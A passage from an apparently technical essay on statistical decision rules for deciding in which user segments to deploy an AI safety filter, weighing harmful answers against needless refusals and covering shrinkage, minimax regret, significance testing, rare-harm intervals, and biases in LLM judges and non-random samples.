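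Grouping related segments has the same purpose, as in the taxonomy smoothing that Kawano and colleagues tested on phi-4. But with only four segments, the grouping can decide which ones get the filter. If the developer groups C with D, their average is −0.7, and no amount of shrinkage towards that average would put the filter in either segment. If the developer instead groups D with coding because most of D's users write code, and C with health because both involve long conversations, each group averages +0.5, and strong shrinkage would put the filter in both C and D. The developer should therefore choose the grouping before seeing the results.

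The developer can also exempt a segment from shrinkage if there is a good reason to expect it to differ. Wolbers and colleagues suggest leaving an effect unshrunk when there is a strong biological reason to expect a difference, for example when a marker relates directly to the drug's target. A filter whose classifier had seen almost no text in D's language would be comparable.

### Defending a value with earlier results

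The most useful evidence about τ or κ would probably come from earlier mitigations tested on the same segments. Ten earlier filters whose effects varied across segments to a similar degree would provide ten times as much information about τ as one filter does. If we ignore sampling error, the 95% interval would shrink to between 0.80 and 1.34 times the estimate. The developer would first have to subtract the contribution of noise from the observed variation.

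Justifying a value of κ requires more caution. The developer could start with the largest distance, across the ten earlier filters, between any segment's effect and the average effect of the same filter. Even if the new filter is the same kind of filter as those ten, there is a 1 in 11 chance that its largest distance will exceed all of theirs. It is therefore sensible to set κ somewhat higher, and Theorem 3 suggests that a value slightly too high does less harm than one too low.

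Without earlier results, the developer can set φ to the effect it designed the filter to have. Wolbers and colleagues recommend this approach for trials, using the effect that the planners hoped to find, and it worked well in their simulations. For a filter meant to gain one point, this assumes that two segments typically differ by about half a point, with a 5% chance that they differ by more than 3.1 points. People who know the product can judge whether those differences are plausible more easily than they can judge τ. φ may be badly wrong if the filter turns out much stronger or weaker than planned, so Wolbers and colleagues advise repeating the analysis with other values.

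Earlier results can also contribute directly to the new estimates. Yavuz and Kaplan describe two methods from clinical trials that limit how much the earlier results count. A power prior counts each old observation as a fraction of a new one, so with a fraction of 0.25, 400 old conversations in D would count as much as 100 new ones. A commensurate prior estimates from the data how closely the old and new results agree, and gives the old ones less weight when they conflict. In D, however, the new estimate is so noisy that a conflict would be hard to detect, so the developer would still need other reasons to believe that the old filter's effect there resembles the new one's.

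## Which mistakes cost more

So far, we have treated withholding a useful filter and imposing a harmful one as equally bad per point of net effect lost. A developer that worries more about one of these mistakes should use a different cut-off. In the example, changing the cut-off can lead the developer to apply the filter to segments C and D, even if it assumes nothing about how alike the segments are.

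### Putting harm and usefulness on one scale

The developer first needs an exchange rate between harmful answers and lost usefulness. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, argues that decisions should depend on costs and benefits in outside units, such as dollars or lives, and not on error rates. For a filter, the unit could be one needless refusal. Let q be the share of requests that are harmful, and V the number of needless refusals that the developer considers as bad as one harmful answer. Then

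θ = V × q × (fall in the rate of harmful answers) − (1 − q) × (rise in the rate of needless refusals)

Anthropic's test results for Claude Sonnet 5 show how much depends on q. With the consumer site's standing instructions, the model's rate of harmful answers to harmful single requests fell by 2.55 percentage points, but its refusal rate on benign ones rose by 0.95 points. The table lists the number of extra refusals per harmful answer avoided. The instructions are worthwhile only if V is larger than that number.

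| Share of requests that are harmful | Extra refusals per harmful answer avoided |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 37 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 372 |

The same instructions are well worth using in a segment where a tenth of requests are harmful. In a segment where only one in a thousand is harmful, they are worth using only if a harmful answer is worse than about 370 refusals. Help with a biological weapon is obviously that bad, but a rude joke probably isn't, so V should differ between kinds of harm.

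The thresholds may be too high for ordinary traffic. If the benign test requests were mostly about sensitive topics, the model would refuse a smaller share of everyday requests than of the test requests. Users also lose less when a weaker model answers their request, as happens with Fable 5, than when it is refused.

The same net effect can also come from different mixes of harm prevented and harm caused. One filter might prevent one harmful answer and cause none, while another prevents three and causes two, for example by cutting off someone in a crisis. A developer that thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it would prefer the first filter, but the two look the same in a comparison of averages. For single prompts, the developer can at least compare the answers to the same prompt with and without the filter, whereas a doctor cannot see the same patient both treated and untreated.

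### Weighting one mistake more than the other

Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, studies a planner who dislikes one kind of mistake more than the other. Type I regret is the loss from adopting an inferior new treatment, and Type II regret is the loss from rejecting a superior one. The planner multiplies one of them by a weight, then chooses the rule that minimizes the larger of the two worst cases.

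With normal errors, the best rule is a cut-off on the estimate. Suppose the developer applies the filter whenever a segment's estimate is at least −cσ. If the filter's true effect is −tσ, the developer wrongly applies it with probability Φ(c − t). The largest regret from this mistake is σ × η(c), where η(a) is again the largest value of tΦ(a − t). By the same reasoning, the largest regret from withholding a useful filter is σ × η(−c).

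A larger c raises the first of these numbers and lowers the second. If the developer counts each point lost by withholding the filter λ times, the best cut-off makes the weighted worst cases equal, so that λ × η(−c) = η(c), or

λ = η(c) / η(−c)

With equal weights, c is zero and the developer's rule is the same as the CES rule, with its ceiling of 0.17σ. The next table gives the cut-offs for larger weights on missed harm.

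| Weight on missed harm (λ) | c | Cut-off in C | Cut-off in D | Filter applied in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A, B |
| 2 | 0.26 | −0.26 | −0.52 | A, B |
| 3 | 0.41 | −0.41 | −0.82 | A, B, C |
| 4 | 0.52 | −0.52 | −1.04 | A, B, C, D |

C's estimate is 0.4 standard errors below zero, so C gets the filter at a weight of about 2.9. D's is 0.5 below, so D needs a weight of about 3.8. At that weight the developer applies the filter everywhere, without using the results from A and B. C also gets the filter before D, whereas under shrinkage some values of τ and κ gave it to D but not to C. Shrinkage moves the noisier estimate further, but here only the distance from zero in standard errors matters.

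With a weight of 4, the worst expected loss in D from wrongly withholding the filter falls from 0.34 to 0.16 points per 100 conversations, but the worst expected loss from wrongly applying it rises from 0.34 to 0.63.

Economists usually consider implementing a harmful policy worse than rejecting a good one. In *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026), for instance, a weight above 1 represents this preference. It makes sense if the status quo is tolerable and the new policy might not be. For a safety filter, the status quo is the unprotected system, so it is less clear which mistake should get the larger weight.

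### Counting severity twice

θ already reflects, through V, that harmful answers are worse than refusals, so this is not a reason to choose a large λ. If the developer counts a harmful answer as 20 refusals and then triples the weight on missed harm for the same reason, it counts the severity twice.

Leaving severity out of θ and putting it only in the cut-off would not work either. Suppose C's estimate of −0.4 is 0.6 points of harm avoided minus 1.0 point of usefulness lost. If harmful answers are twice as bad as the developer assumed, the estimate should be +0.2, and C should get the filter. With the original scale and a weight of 3, C does get it, but only because the test was small. With a hundred times as much data, σ would be 0.1 and the cut-off −0.04. If the estimate stayed at −0.4, the filter would be withheld, and more data would only make the developer more confident in the wrong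 decision.

A weight in the cut-off affects only how the developer handles uncertainty, so its influence disappears as the evidence improves. It suits concerns about the mistake itself, such as being held responsible for a harm after deciding not to use an available protection. A concern that would still matter to a developer who knew every true effect belongs in θ instead.

### Statistical significance as a condition for deployment

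A developer might apply a mitigation only where its benefit is statistically significant. This is a familiar convention: Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, notes that international guidelines for drug approval require such tests explicitly. A one-sided test at the 5% level applies the filter only if the estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. The implied weight is

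η(1.645) / η(−1.645) ≈ 0.837 / 0.0082 ≈ 102

The developer is now acting as though a point lost by using the filter needlessly were 102 times as bad as a point lost by leaving it out. Opocher reports that the ratio is about 970 at the 1% significance level.

The largest regret within a segment is now about 0.84σ, almost five times the CES rule's ceiling. In D, that is an average loss of 1.67 points per 100 conversations. It occurs if the filter's true effect is +2.92, in which case the developer would withhold the filter in 57% of tests. Over all traffic, the ceiling rises from 0.133 to 0.65. Because the ceiling is proportional to σ, the developer would need about 24 times as much data to bring it back to 0.133.

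Kitagawa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for average squared regret. A planner who requires statistical significance needs 12 times as many observations to match the worst case of their fractional rule, while one who uses the sign of the estimated effect needs 1.4 times as many.

On the actual results in the example, the significance rule makes the same choices as the CES rule, because A and B pass the test easily. But suppose the filter is already running everywhere, and the developer removes it only where it is significantly harmful. Then all four segments keep it. The convention now puts the weight of 102 on missed harm, although the filter and its effects are the same. If a developer relies on significance, whether C and D get the filter depends on whether they already had it.

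The weight of 102 looks extreme partly because regret depends on the size of the loss. Tetenov's slides also give the weight for a planner who counts mistakes regardless of size. When the true effect is close to zero, a 5% test accepts a bad treatment up to 5% of the time and rejects a good one up to 95% of the time, so the weight that balances them is 19. *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice* (Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2025) notes that researchers often plan for a 20% chance of missing an effect of some minimum size and ignore smaller ones, which reduces the implied weight to 4. With regret, the weight becomes 102 because the test rarely accepts a treatment that does more than slight harm but often rejects treatments with sizeable benefits.

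*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* gives an example of the harm that ignoring the size of losses can do. Patients live for one year on the usual treatment and would live for either four months or five years on a new one. The conventional error rates are a 5% chance of adopting the new treatment if it is worse and a 20% chance of rejecting it if it is better. The expected losses are then 1/30 of a year if it is worse and 4/5 of a year if it is better. Swapping the error rates raises the smaller loss to 2/15 of a year but cuts the larger one by three quarters, to 1/5 of a year.

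*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) adds that the theory of testing doesn't justify these error rates, or a clinician accepting a much higher chance of one mistake than of the other. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) recommends using regret because regret treats both error probabilities alike.

No fixed significance level would reproduce a decision based on drawbacks and benefits. Gelman explains that one can translate such a decision into a p-value cut-off, but the cut-off will then depend on the data. With shrinkage, for example, each segment's cut-off depends on the other segments' results.

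### When a strict test makes sense

One good argument for significance tests is that they can deter people from proposing treatments they know don't work. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) models a company that knows whether its drug works and decides whether to pay for a trial. The regulator doesn't know whether the drug works, but can commit to a test in advance. The company won't run a trial of a useless drug if the drug's chance of passing is smaller than the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval.

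The right significance level therefore depends on costs and profits. For an average drug in the final stage of trials, Tetenov divides costs of $119.2 million by profits of about $802 million, which gives a level of about 15%. For drugs in the top tenth by sales, the level is 2.7%.

Something similar could happen inside an AI company if product teams could run their own tests and request exemptions from a filter. If an exemption is worth 50 times what a test costs, a team gains on average by trying for it, even when the team knows the exemption is harmful, unless the chance of success is below 2%. A strict test for exemptions would discourage such attempts. But if the developer tests every segment itself, as in the example, teams can't make these attempts, so the argument doesn't support the 5% level.

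Tests and minimax regret can disagree in either direction. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) compares them on subgroups from an experiment that gave people information as the treatment. Most disagreements arose because the test was too strict. In 18 subgroups, however, the information would be withheld under the minimax-regret rule although a test supported providing it, 2 at the 5% level and 16 only at the 10% level. Many of these subgroups had treatment and control groups of very different sizes, and in such cases Stoye's exact rule differs from a comparison of averages. A developer can avoid most of this problem by keeping the treatment and control groups equal in size.

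### Whose losses count

Regret adds up losses in proportion to traffic, so a one-point loss in A counts four times as much as the same loss in D. This doesn't disadvantage small segments when the developer decides each segment separately, because multiplying a segment's losses by a positive number doesn't change which choice is better there. For the same reason, the minimax-regret shrinkage weights don't depend on traffic.

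When one decision covers several segments, each segment's share of traffic determines how much it counts toward the overall effect. Suppose the filter's true effects are +2.0 in A, +1.4 in B, −0.4 in C and −8 in D. Applying it everywhere gains 0.34 points per 100 conversations overall, which is better than applying it nowhere, despite the severe damage in D. The total would turn negative only if the loss in D exceeded 11.4 points.

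Borrowing strength has a subtler effect on small segments. Under empirical Bayes with τ = 1, the results in A and B make up 55% of the adjusted estimate for D, and D's own result makes up only 27%. Whether speakers of D's language get the filter therefore depends largely on results from other segments. This may still serve them well, since their own result is so noisy. But if the filter's effect in their language is unusual, borrowing can lead to the wrong decision, which would harm them while barely changing the total.

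This can be hard to see in the total. For example, if the true κ is 2, the guarantee under the minimax weights for κ = 0.5 is only 1.5 times as bad over all traffic as under the CES rule, but 2.7 times as bad within D, at 0.91 points per 100 conversations.

A developer could instead guarantee that expected regret never exceeds, for example, 0.4 points per 100 conversations in any segment. The CES rule meets this guarantee without any assumption about how much the segments differ. Shrinkage with κ = 0.5 lowers the limit for D to 0.25 points, but only if D is within half a point of the average. A developer that promises to protect every segment should therefore be more reluctant to use shrinkage than one that cares only about the total.

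A fairness constraint instead limits which policies the developer may choose. In the slides on treatment with many covariates, Tetenov mentions the requirement that the share of people treated not vary with race. An equivalent rule for languages would require the developer to filter the same share of traffic in each language. In the example, if A, B and C contain the traffic in all languages other than D's, a filter in A and B covers 78% of that traffic, but D can only be filtered entirely or not at all. The developer would have to treat everyone alike or divide D by topic, which would make D's results even noisier.

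Applying a filter equally across segments can also burden some users more than others. If the classifier is less accurate in D's language, users there will get more needless refusals. A limit on needless refusals in each segment would address this more directly, although the developer would need enough benign conversations in D to check whether the limit is met.

Tetenov's slides also cover welfare measures that give more weight to people who are worse off. A person's weight depends on their rank among everyone, so helping one group changes the weights of the others. The developer would have to evaluate whole policies instead of deciding each segment separately. However, simply counting D's losses three times would leave separate decisions unchanged, for the same reason that traffic shares do.

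### When the budget is limited

The developer may not be able to filter every segment that would benefit. Suppose human reviewers check the flagged conversations and can support the filter on only 40% of traffic. The developer then has to rank the segments instead of filtering every one with a positive effect. Segment A has the highest estimated effect and uses all of the reviewers' capacity, so B goes without the filter even though the filter would very probably help there.

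Shrinkage can change a ranking even when every estimate is positive. If D's estimate had been +3.0 instead of −1.0, D would rank first on the unadjusted estimates, and a quarter of the budget would move from A to D. But shrinkage reduces D's estimate more than A's because D's standard error is four times as large. With τ = 1, the adjusted estimates are +1.87 in A, +1.68 in D and +1.39 in B, so the whole budget stays with A.

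Opocher describes a similar problem studied by Yamin (2026), in which a government divides a fixed budget among households but has only noisy estimates of how poor each one is. Treating the estimates as exact is inadmissible, meaning that some other rule is never worse and sometimes better. An empirical Bayes rule did considerably better in simulations.

If the mitigation can cover only a limited number of conversations, the developer should rank segments by effect per conversation, regardless of their size. If each segment needs its own engineering work and the team has time for only two, the developer should rank them by effect per conversation multiplied by traffic. D would then need an effect of +4.2 to match B's +1.4. A developer that wants to avoid always neglecting small languages could reserve part of the budget for them, but this would somewhat reduce the total benefit.

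### Expected loss or worst-case regret

After choosing λ and deciding whose losses count, the decision-maker still has to choose between minimising average loss and minimising worst-case loss. Armstrong and colleagues trace arguments for both to Leonard Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*.

Savage defended averages by arguing that anyone whose choices satisfy certain rules of consistency acts as if they had assigned a probability to each possible state of the world, called a prior, and minimised expected loss under it. Critics have questioned these rules ever since Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that reasonable people may violate them when they don't know the probabilities. Still, a prior lets the developer use what it already knows and draw conclusions directly from the results it observed.

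The prior also affects how heavily the developer must weight missed harm to justify applying the filter in D. With τ = 2, the expected loss in D is 0.67 from applying the filter and 0.55 from withholding it, so a weight of just over 1.2 is enough. With τ = 1, the developer applies the filter even with equal weights. A flat prior, which treats all effects as equally likely in advance and uses only D's own result, requires a weight of about 3.5, close to the 3.8 under minimax regret. The disagreement about D therefore comes much more from whether to use the other segments' results than from whether to minimise average or worst-case loss.

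Savage's argument for judging a rule by its worst case is about group decisions. Suppose a safety team expects the filter to help everywhere, a product team expects it to ruin fiction, and they will never agree on a prior. If they commit to a rule before the test, the largest loss any member could expect, whatever their prior, is the rule's worst-case loss. If that is small, Savage wrote, "no member will feel that the suggestion is a serious mistake." Armstrong and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to regret.

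Under the CES rule, the two teams could agree to a ceiling of 0.133 points per 100 conversations across all traffic. The people responsible for D face a ceiling of 0.34 in their own segment and might be harder to persuade. Savage did not expect every group to accept such a rule.

Everyone also has to keep to the agreement after seeing the results. Someone who was confident that the filter would help in D will want to ignore an estimate of −1.0, and may be right to do so under their own prior. Similarly, *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* notes that a reasonable decision-maker could want to abandon the minimax-regret rule after seeing evidence as strong as that in the subgroups where the test supported treatment and the rule did not. Armstrong and colleagues compare committing to the rule with publishing a preanalysis plan, in which researchers set out their method before they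 collect the data. A developer that chooses minimax regret to settle a disagreement should likewise write down the rule, including λ and the exchange rate V, before anyone sees the estimates. A developer that has no disagreement to settle and has good evidence from earlier filters can make better use of that evidence by minimizing expected loss under a prior.

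## Errors that the standard errors leave out

All the calculations so far assume normal, independent errors and a known σ. AI evaluations often break these assumptions, which harms some decision rules more than others. Researchers have measured most of these failures on real or simulated AI evaluations, but not in decisions about where to apply a mitigation, so the consequences for the filter are calculated from the example, not measured.

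### No harmful answers in 200

Suppose the developer runs a new test in segment D, with 200 prompts that it tries both with and without the filter, and gets no harmful answer either way. It also knows from a large log of ordinary traffic that the filter costs 0.3 points of usefulness there. The estimated net effect is −0.3. The usual standard error of a rate r measured on N prompts is

√( r × (1 − r) / N )

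which is zero when r is zero.

A standard error of zero does the most harm in rules that use σ to set weights. With σ = 0, both empirical Bayes and minimax-regret shrinkage give D's own estimate a weight of 1, so it stays at −0.3 regardless of τ or κ. In the precision-weighted average, D's weight is infinite, so the pooled estimate is also −0.3, and a developer using it would withhold the filter everywhere, including in A.

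In fact, 200 harmless answers are fairly weak evidence. These are the 95% intervals for the rate of harmful answers after 0 in 200.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.88% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 1.83% |
| Beta distribution, uniform prior | 0.01% to 1.82% |

The bootstrap fails because it resamples the test results, and resampling 200 harmless answers only gives more harmless answers. By the other three methods, as many as 1.8 in 100 unfiltered conversations could produce a harmful answer. At that rate, preventing every harmful answer would be worth six times what the filter costs.

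In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The approximation is much worse for rare harms. If the true rate is 0.5%, a test of 200 prompts has a 37% chance of finding nothing, so the interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

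Kawano and colleagues had the same problem with phi-4. They excluded a task type from their accuracy measures when all its sampled grades agreed, which removed fewer than one of the 34 task types on average. A developer testing for rare harms can't do this, because in many segments the most likely test result is no harmful answers.

The CES rule doesn't use σ to decide, but its expected loss can still exceed the guaranteed maximum when harms are rare. Suppose 0.2% of a segment's unfiltered conversations produce a harmful answer, and a filter prevents all of them but has a known downside of 0.1 points. The true net effect is +0.1 points. The developer withholds the filter whenever 200 unfiltered test conversations contain no harmful answer, which happens 67% of the time. The normal approximation gives 38%. The expected loss is 0.067 points per 100 conversations, above the supposed maximum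 of 0.054. Manski's bound still holds, but at 3 points it is too loose to be much help.

Weighting segments by their estimated precision can give misleading results when there are only a few harmful answers. If one segment of 200 conversations has one harmful answer and another of the same size has three, the usual formula gives the first about three times the weight of the second. The weighted average is then 0.75% instead of 1%. Segments with few harmful answers by chance look the most precise, so the pooled harm rate is too low.

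### Better intervals for small samples

For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Beta distribution, since Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends Wilson for samples of 15 to 100. For a difference between two results on the same prompts, Arawjo prefers a method by Bonett and Price to the Bayesian one that Bowyer and colleagues proposed. The Bonett and Price method had better coverage in the worst cases in simulations.

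The Bonett-Price method adds two imaginary prompts to the data, one where the filter helped and one where it did harm. For D, the standard error becomes √2/202, or 0.70 points. With τ = 1, the weight on D's own estimate falls from 1 to 0.67, and the shrunk estimate rises from −0.3 to +0.07. The developer would therefore apply the filter, but by a narrow margin.

A beta-binomial model avoids the normal approximation. It treats each segment's harm rate as a draw from a Beta distribution and the number of harmful answers as a binomial count. Suppose other segments suggest harm rates of about 2% without the filter and 0.5% with it, and the developer gives this information as much weight as 100 conversations. After no harmful answers in 200 conversations, the expected rates in segment D are 0.67% and 0.17%. The filter then reduces expected harm by 0.5 points, or 0.2 points after subtracting its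 drawbacks. If the developer gives the other segments only as much weight as 10 conversations, the expected reduction is 0.07 points, which is too small to outweigh the drawbacks. The model corrects the standard error, but the developer still has to judge how similar the segments are.

Even a correct interval can be too wide to be useful when there is too little data. Arawjo compared eight prompts for a small language model by repeatedly drawing 20 of 120 test items. Ordinary bootstrap intervals for the difference between two prompts contained the true difference 88% of the time instead of 95%. In about 90% of draws, at least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals missed the true difference, even after an adjustment for multiple comparisons. With Bonett-Price intervals, this happened in 0.6% of draws. But with 20 items, the Bonett-Price intervals ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws,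 compared with 97% with 80 items.

### Repeated answers to the same prompts

Some test conversations tell the developer little that others haven't already. If D's 240 conversations in each arm are really 24 prompts with 10 answers each, a prompt that gets one harmful answer will probably get more. Let ρ be the correlation between two answers to the same prompt, and m the number of answers per prompt. Then

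Effective number of conversations = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, the 240 conversations provide about as much information as 65 independent ones, and D's standard error is 3.8 instead of 2.0. The CES rule would make the same decision, but its ceiling within D rises from 0.34 to 0.65. Under empirical Bayes with τ = 1, the weight on D's estimate should be 0.06 instead of 0.20. If the developer estimates τ from the same results, ignoring the repetition also makes that estimate too large, because the method counts the extra noise as real differences between segments.

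Increasing the number of answers per prompt from 10 to 100 raises the effective number of independent answers only from 65 to 78, while using ten times as many prompts with 10 answers each would raise it to about 650. Answers are also correlated when prompts share a template or ask about the same document.

The standard repair is a clustered standard error, which adds the covariance of results within each group:

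Clustered variance = usual variance + (1/N²) × sum of (y − ȳ)(y′ − ȳ)

Here y and y′ are the results of two different conversations in the same group, ȳ is the overall average, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on this formula also had the wrong coverage in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian model that includes the groups. The formula also doesn't help when no harm was observed in a test, because every term is then zero.

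Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, use beta-binomial models and mixtures of Beta distributions to separate the randomness in a system's answers to one prompt from the differences between prompts. The distinction matters for safety when users can retry a prompt. A prompt with a 2% chance of a harmful answer will usually produce none in five attempts, so it can look safe, but someone who tries it 60 times has a 70% chance of getting at least one.

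Tironi and colleagues used five attempts per question to predict two measures of success over 60 attempts. On 3,600 science questions, their model had an average error of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 from plugging in each question's observed success rate. On 30 mathematics problems, the average error was 4.8 points, compared with 12.9. For a test of that size, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide because they included the uncertainty from having so few problems. These were all reasoning benchmarks, and the model assumes that attempts at one question are independent given its difficulty, which would not hold for a user who learns from each refusal.

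### Testing the same prompts with and without the filter

If the developer tests the filter on one set of prompts and the unfiltered system on another, one set may happen to be harder. Using the same prompts in both arms can be a large advantage, because the developer can then calculate the difference for each prompt, which largely cancels out difficulty, and take the standard error of those differences.

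The gain from paired tests should be especially large for a filter that leaves most conversations unchanged. Suppose about 5% of D's conversations go badly with or without the filter, and the filter changes the outcome for only 7 of 240 prompts. The standard error is then about 1.1 points instead of 2.0, and the CES rule's ceiling within D falls from 0.34 to 0.19. With separate prompts, the developer would need more than three times as many in each arm to get the same standard error. Paired tests help every rule, but they help the CES rule most because nothing else in that rule reduces the noise in D.

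Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, explain mathematically why some shared errors cancel and others don't. When a hidden factor affects all the items in a benchmark, their results are correlated, and the score's error has two parts:

Error in the score = sampling error given the hidden factor + effect of the hidden factor

More items reduce only the sampling error. But Lin and colleagues prove that, when all items respond to the hidden factor in the same way, its effect cancels out of any comparison whose weights add up to zero, such as a subsample's average minus the full benchmark's average. By analogy, subtracting the result without the filter from the result with it removes any error that shifts both equally, such as the effect of a grader that is too strict about everything.

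### A judge error that every segment shares

Developers often use a language model to judge the answers. If the judge misses needless refusals, the filter looks better than it is. Pairing doesn't remove this error because it affects only the filtered answers.

When the error is the same in every segment, pooling can't remove it either. Suppose the judge shifts all four estimates by the same unknown amount, typically about 0.5 points. The standard error of the precision-weighted average rises from 0.35 to 0.61, and no amount of test data can bring it below 0.5. If the filter has the same effect everywhere, this pooling rule's largest regret rises from 0.060 to 0.104. The CES rule's ceiling rises much less in proportion, from 0.133 to 0.161. Its expected regret depends only on the size of the error in each segment, not on whether the errors are related, but a shared error makes the rule more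 likely to choose wrongly in several segments at once.

A shared error also can't be detected from the differences between segments. If the judge overrates the filter by 0.8 points in every segment, those differences stay the same, and so do estimates of τ. With τ = 1, the adjusted estimates for C and D are +0.3 and +0.6. Removing the error lowers them to −0.5 and −0.2, so the developer should withhold the filter from both. The CES rule already does this, but only by luck. If the judge had underrated the filter by 0.8 points instead, the rule would have been wrong about C.

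*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar limit in 22 benchmarks for AI agents. The shared condition was the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and take actions. Some models do better with one scaffold than another, so a ranking based on only a few scaffolds partly reflects which ones the evaluators chose. Testing the models on infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of a benchmark's ranking by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1.

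Hardy and colleagues studied only scaffolds. If judges work the same way, the developer should add judges instead of conversations. With J judges whose errors are independent, the variance from judge error falls to 1/J of its original size. But language models often share biases, such as preferring longer answers, so several judges may make the same mistake, and human labels are a safer remedy.

### Judges that are less accurate in some segments

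Judge errors can also make segments appear to differ when they don't. Arawjo had six language models from six providers score 860 essays that English learners had written on four topics. Trained raters had found no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.47). The models' average scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), including in three of the six pairwise comparisons. The main error was small: the models overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

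The usual check, agreement with human raters, would not have caught this. On 120 essays, the models' agreement with the raters was 0.66 (weighted κ), which researchers conventionally call "substantial". In Arawjo's simulations of rating scales, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was between about 0.8 and 0.9, probably because a small bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random error. For yes-or-no grades, better agreement did reduce the risk, but at a κ of 0.81 about 37% of tests could still show a difference where there was none.

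Errors that differ between segments hurt the CES rule most in a small segment. Suppose the judge underrates the filter by 1.5 points in D's language only. The developer sees −1.0 when a fair judge would have given +0.5, so under the CES rule it wrongly withholds the filter from D. Under empirical Bayes with τ = 1, the error lowers D's adjusted estimate by 0.4 points. But shrinkage also spreads errors between segments. The same error in A would lower A's adjusted estimate by 1.3 points and D's by 0.4.

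The developer can correct the judge with human labels on a random subset of conversations:

Corrected average = judge's average over all conversations + average of (human score − judge's score) over the labelled ones

This method is called prediction-powered inference, and Kawano and colleagues' estimators use a form of it. It works whichever way the judge is biased, as long as the human labels are good and the labelled conversations are a random sample. With 30 labels per topic, the corrected essay scores no longer differed significantly (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random sets of labels and got a significant result in only 5% of them.

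Arawjo also simulated a judge that favoured long answers in a comparison of two sets of instructions for a writing assistant. The new instructions improved the answers by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortened them, and the judge scored the new answers 0.08 points lower than the old ones. Correcting the judge's scores with 15 human labels for each version gave an estimated improvement of 1.43 points. A safety mitigation that makes answers shorter or more cautious could cause the same error, so the developer needs human labels for answers both with and without the mitigation. In a paired test, people should label both answers to the same prompt.

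Correcting the judge makes the standard errors larger, because they now include the uncertainty about its bias. If N_lab of N conversations have human labels, and r is the correlation between human and judge scores, then

Effective number of human labels = N_lab / (1 − r² × (1 − N_lab/N))

Suppose D's standard error of 2.0 treated the judge's grades as correct, so it covered only the uncertainty about how the judge would grade. If 30 of the 240 conversations in each arm have human labels and r² = 0.4, the developer has the equivalent of about 46 human labels per arm. The standard error is then about 4.6, and the CES rule's ceiling within D rises to 0.78.

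Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition, with 15 as an absolute minimum, and an r² of at least 0.4. If r² is below 0.2, the judge adds almost nothing to the human labels. The developer should also use separate data to adjust the judge's instructions; otherwise, the judge will look more accurate on the labelled conversations than it really is.

For rare harms, 30 labels are too few. If 1% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 30 will contain no harmful answers 74% of the time, and such a sample can't show how often the judge misses them. The developer could have people label every answer the judge flags and a large random sample of the rest, then weight the labels to account for the different sampling rates.

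### Conversations that were not sampled at random

That weighting works only if the developer knows how likely each conversation was to receive a label. Conversations often reach human reviewers because a user complained or an automatic system flagged them. Kawano and colleagues used PRISM, the dataset of user ratings from their earlier tests, to show the effect of this kind of selection. They sampled rejected responses about twice as often as chosen ones, then calculated average satisfaction as if the sample were random. The estimates were too low because users had given chosen responses an average of 81.7 points out of 100 and rejected ones 54.1.

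More labels narrowed the intervals but did not remove the bias, so coverage fell well below 95%. For example, if the bias equals one standard error, a 95% interval contains the true value 83% of the time. With four times as much data, the same bias equals two standard errors, and coverage drops to 48%.

In this demonstration, the correlation between a response's rating and whether it entered the sample was only about 0.03, and the resulting bias was similar to that of a typical online opt-in survey. An automated judge couldn't correct the bias because its scores didn't capture most of what made the sample unrepresentative. The judge's scores for chosen and rejected responses differed by about 5 points, while the users' own ratings differed by about 28.

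Biased sampling can reverse the sign of a safety filter's estimated net effect. Suppose the filter prevents a harmful answer to 4% of harmful requests and needlessly refuses 1% of benign ones, and the developer counts one harmful answer as 10 refusals. If 10% of requests in a sample of flagged conversations are harmful, the filter's net benefit per 100 requests is equal to avoiding 3.1 refusals. If only 1% of requests in the segment's real traffic are harmful, the filter does net harm there, equal to adding 0.6 refusals per 100 requests. Collecting more flagged conversations would shrink the standard error but leave the bias in place.

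These errors do the most damage when a rule gives more weight to precise estimates, because complaints and flags can easily supply a lot of data. If flagged conversations reduced segment D's standard error from 2.0 to 0.5, empirical Bayes with τ = 1 would raise the weight on its estimate from 0.2 to 0.8, even though the estimate had become less trustworthy.

Kawano and colleagues recommend a probability sample, in which every conversation has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. The developer can still select harmful requests more often, as long as it weights the results to compensate. In the filter example, it would multiply results for harmful requests by 0.1 and results for benign ones by 1.1. If the chances were unknown, the developer would have to assume how conversations were selected, and it couldn't check that assumption from the labelled conversations alone.

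### Segments chosen after the results

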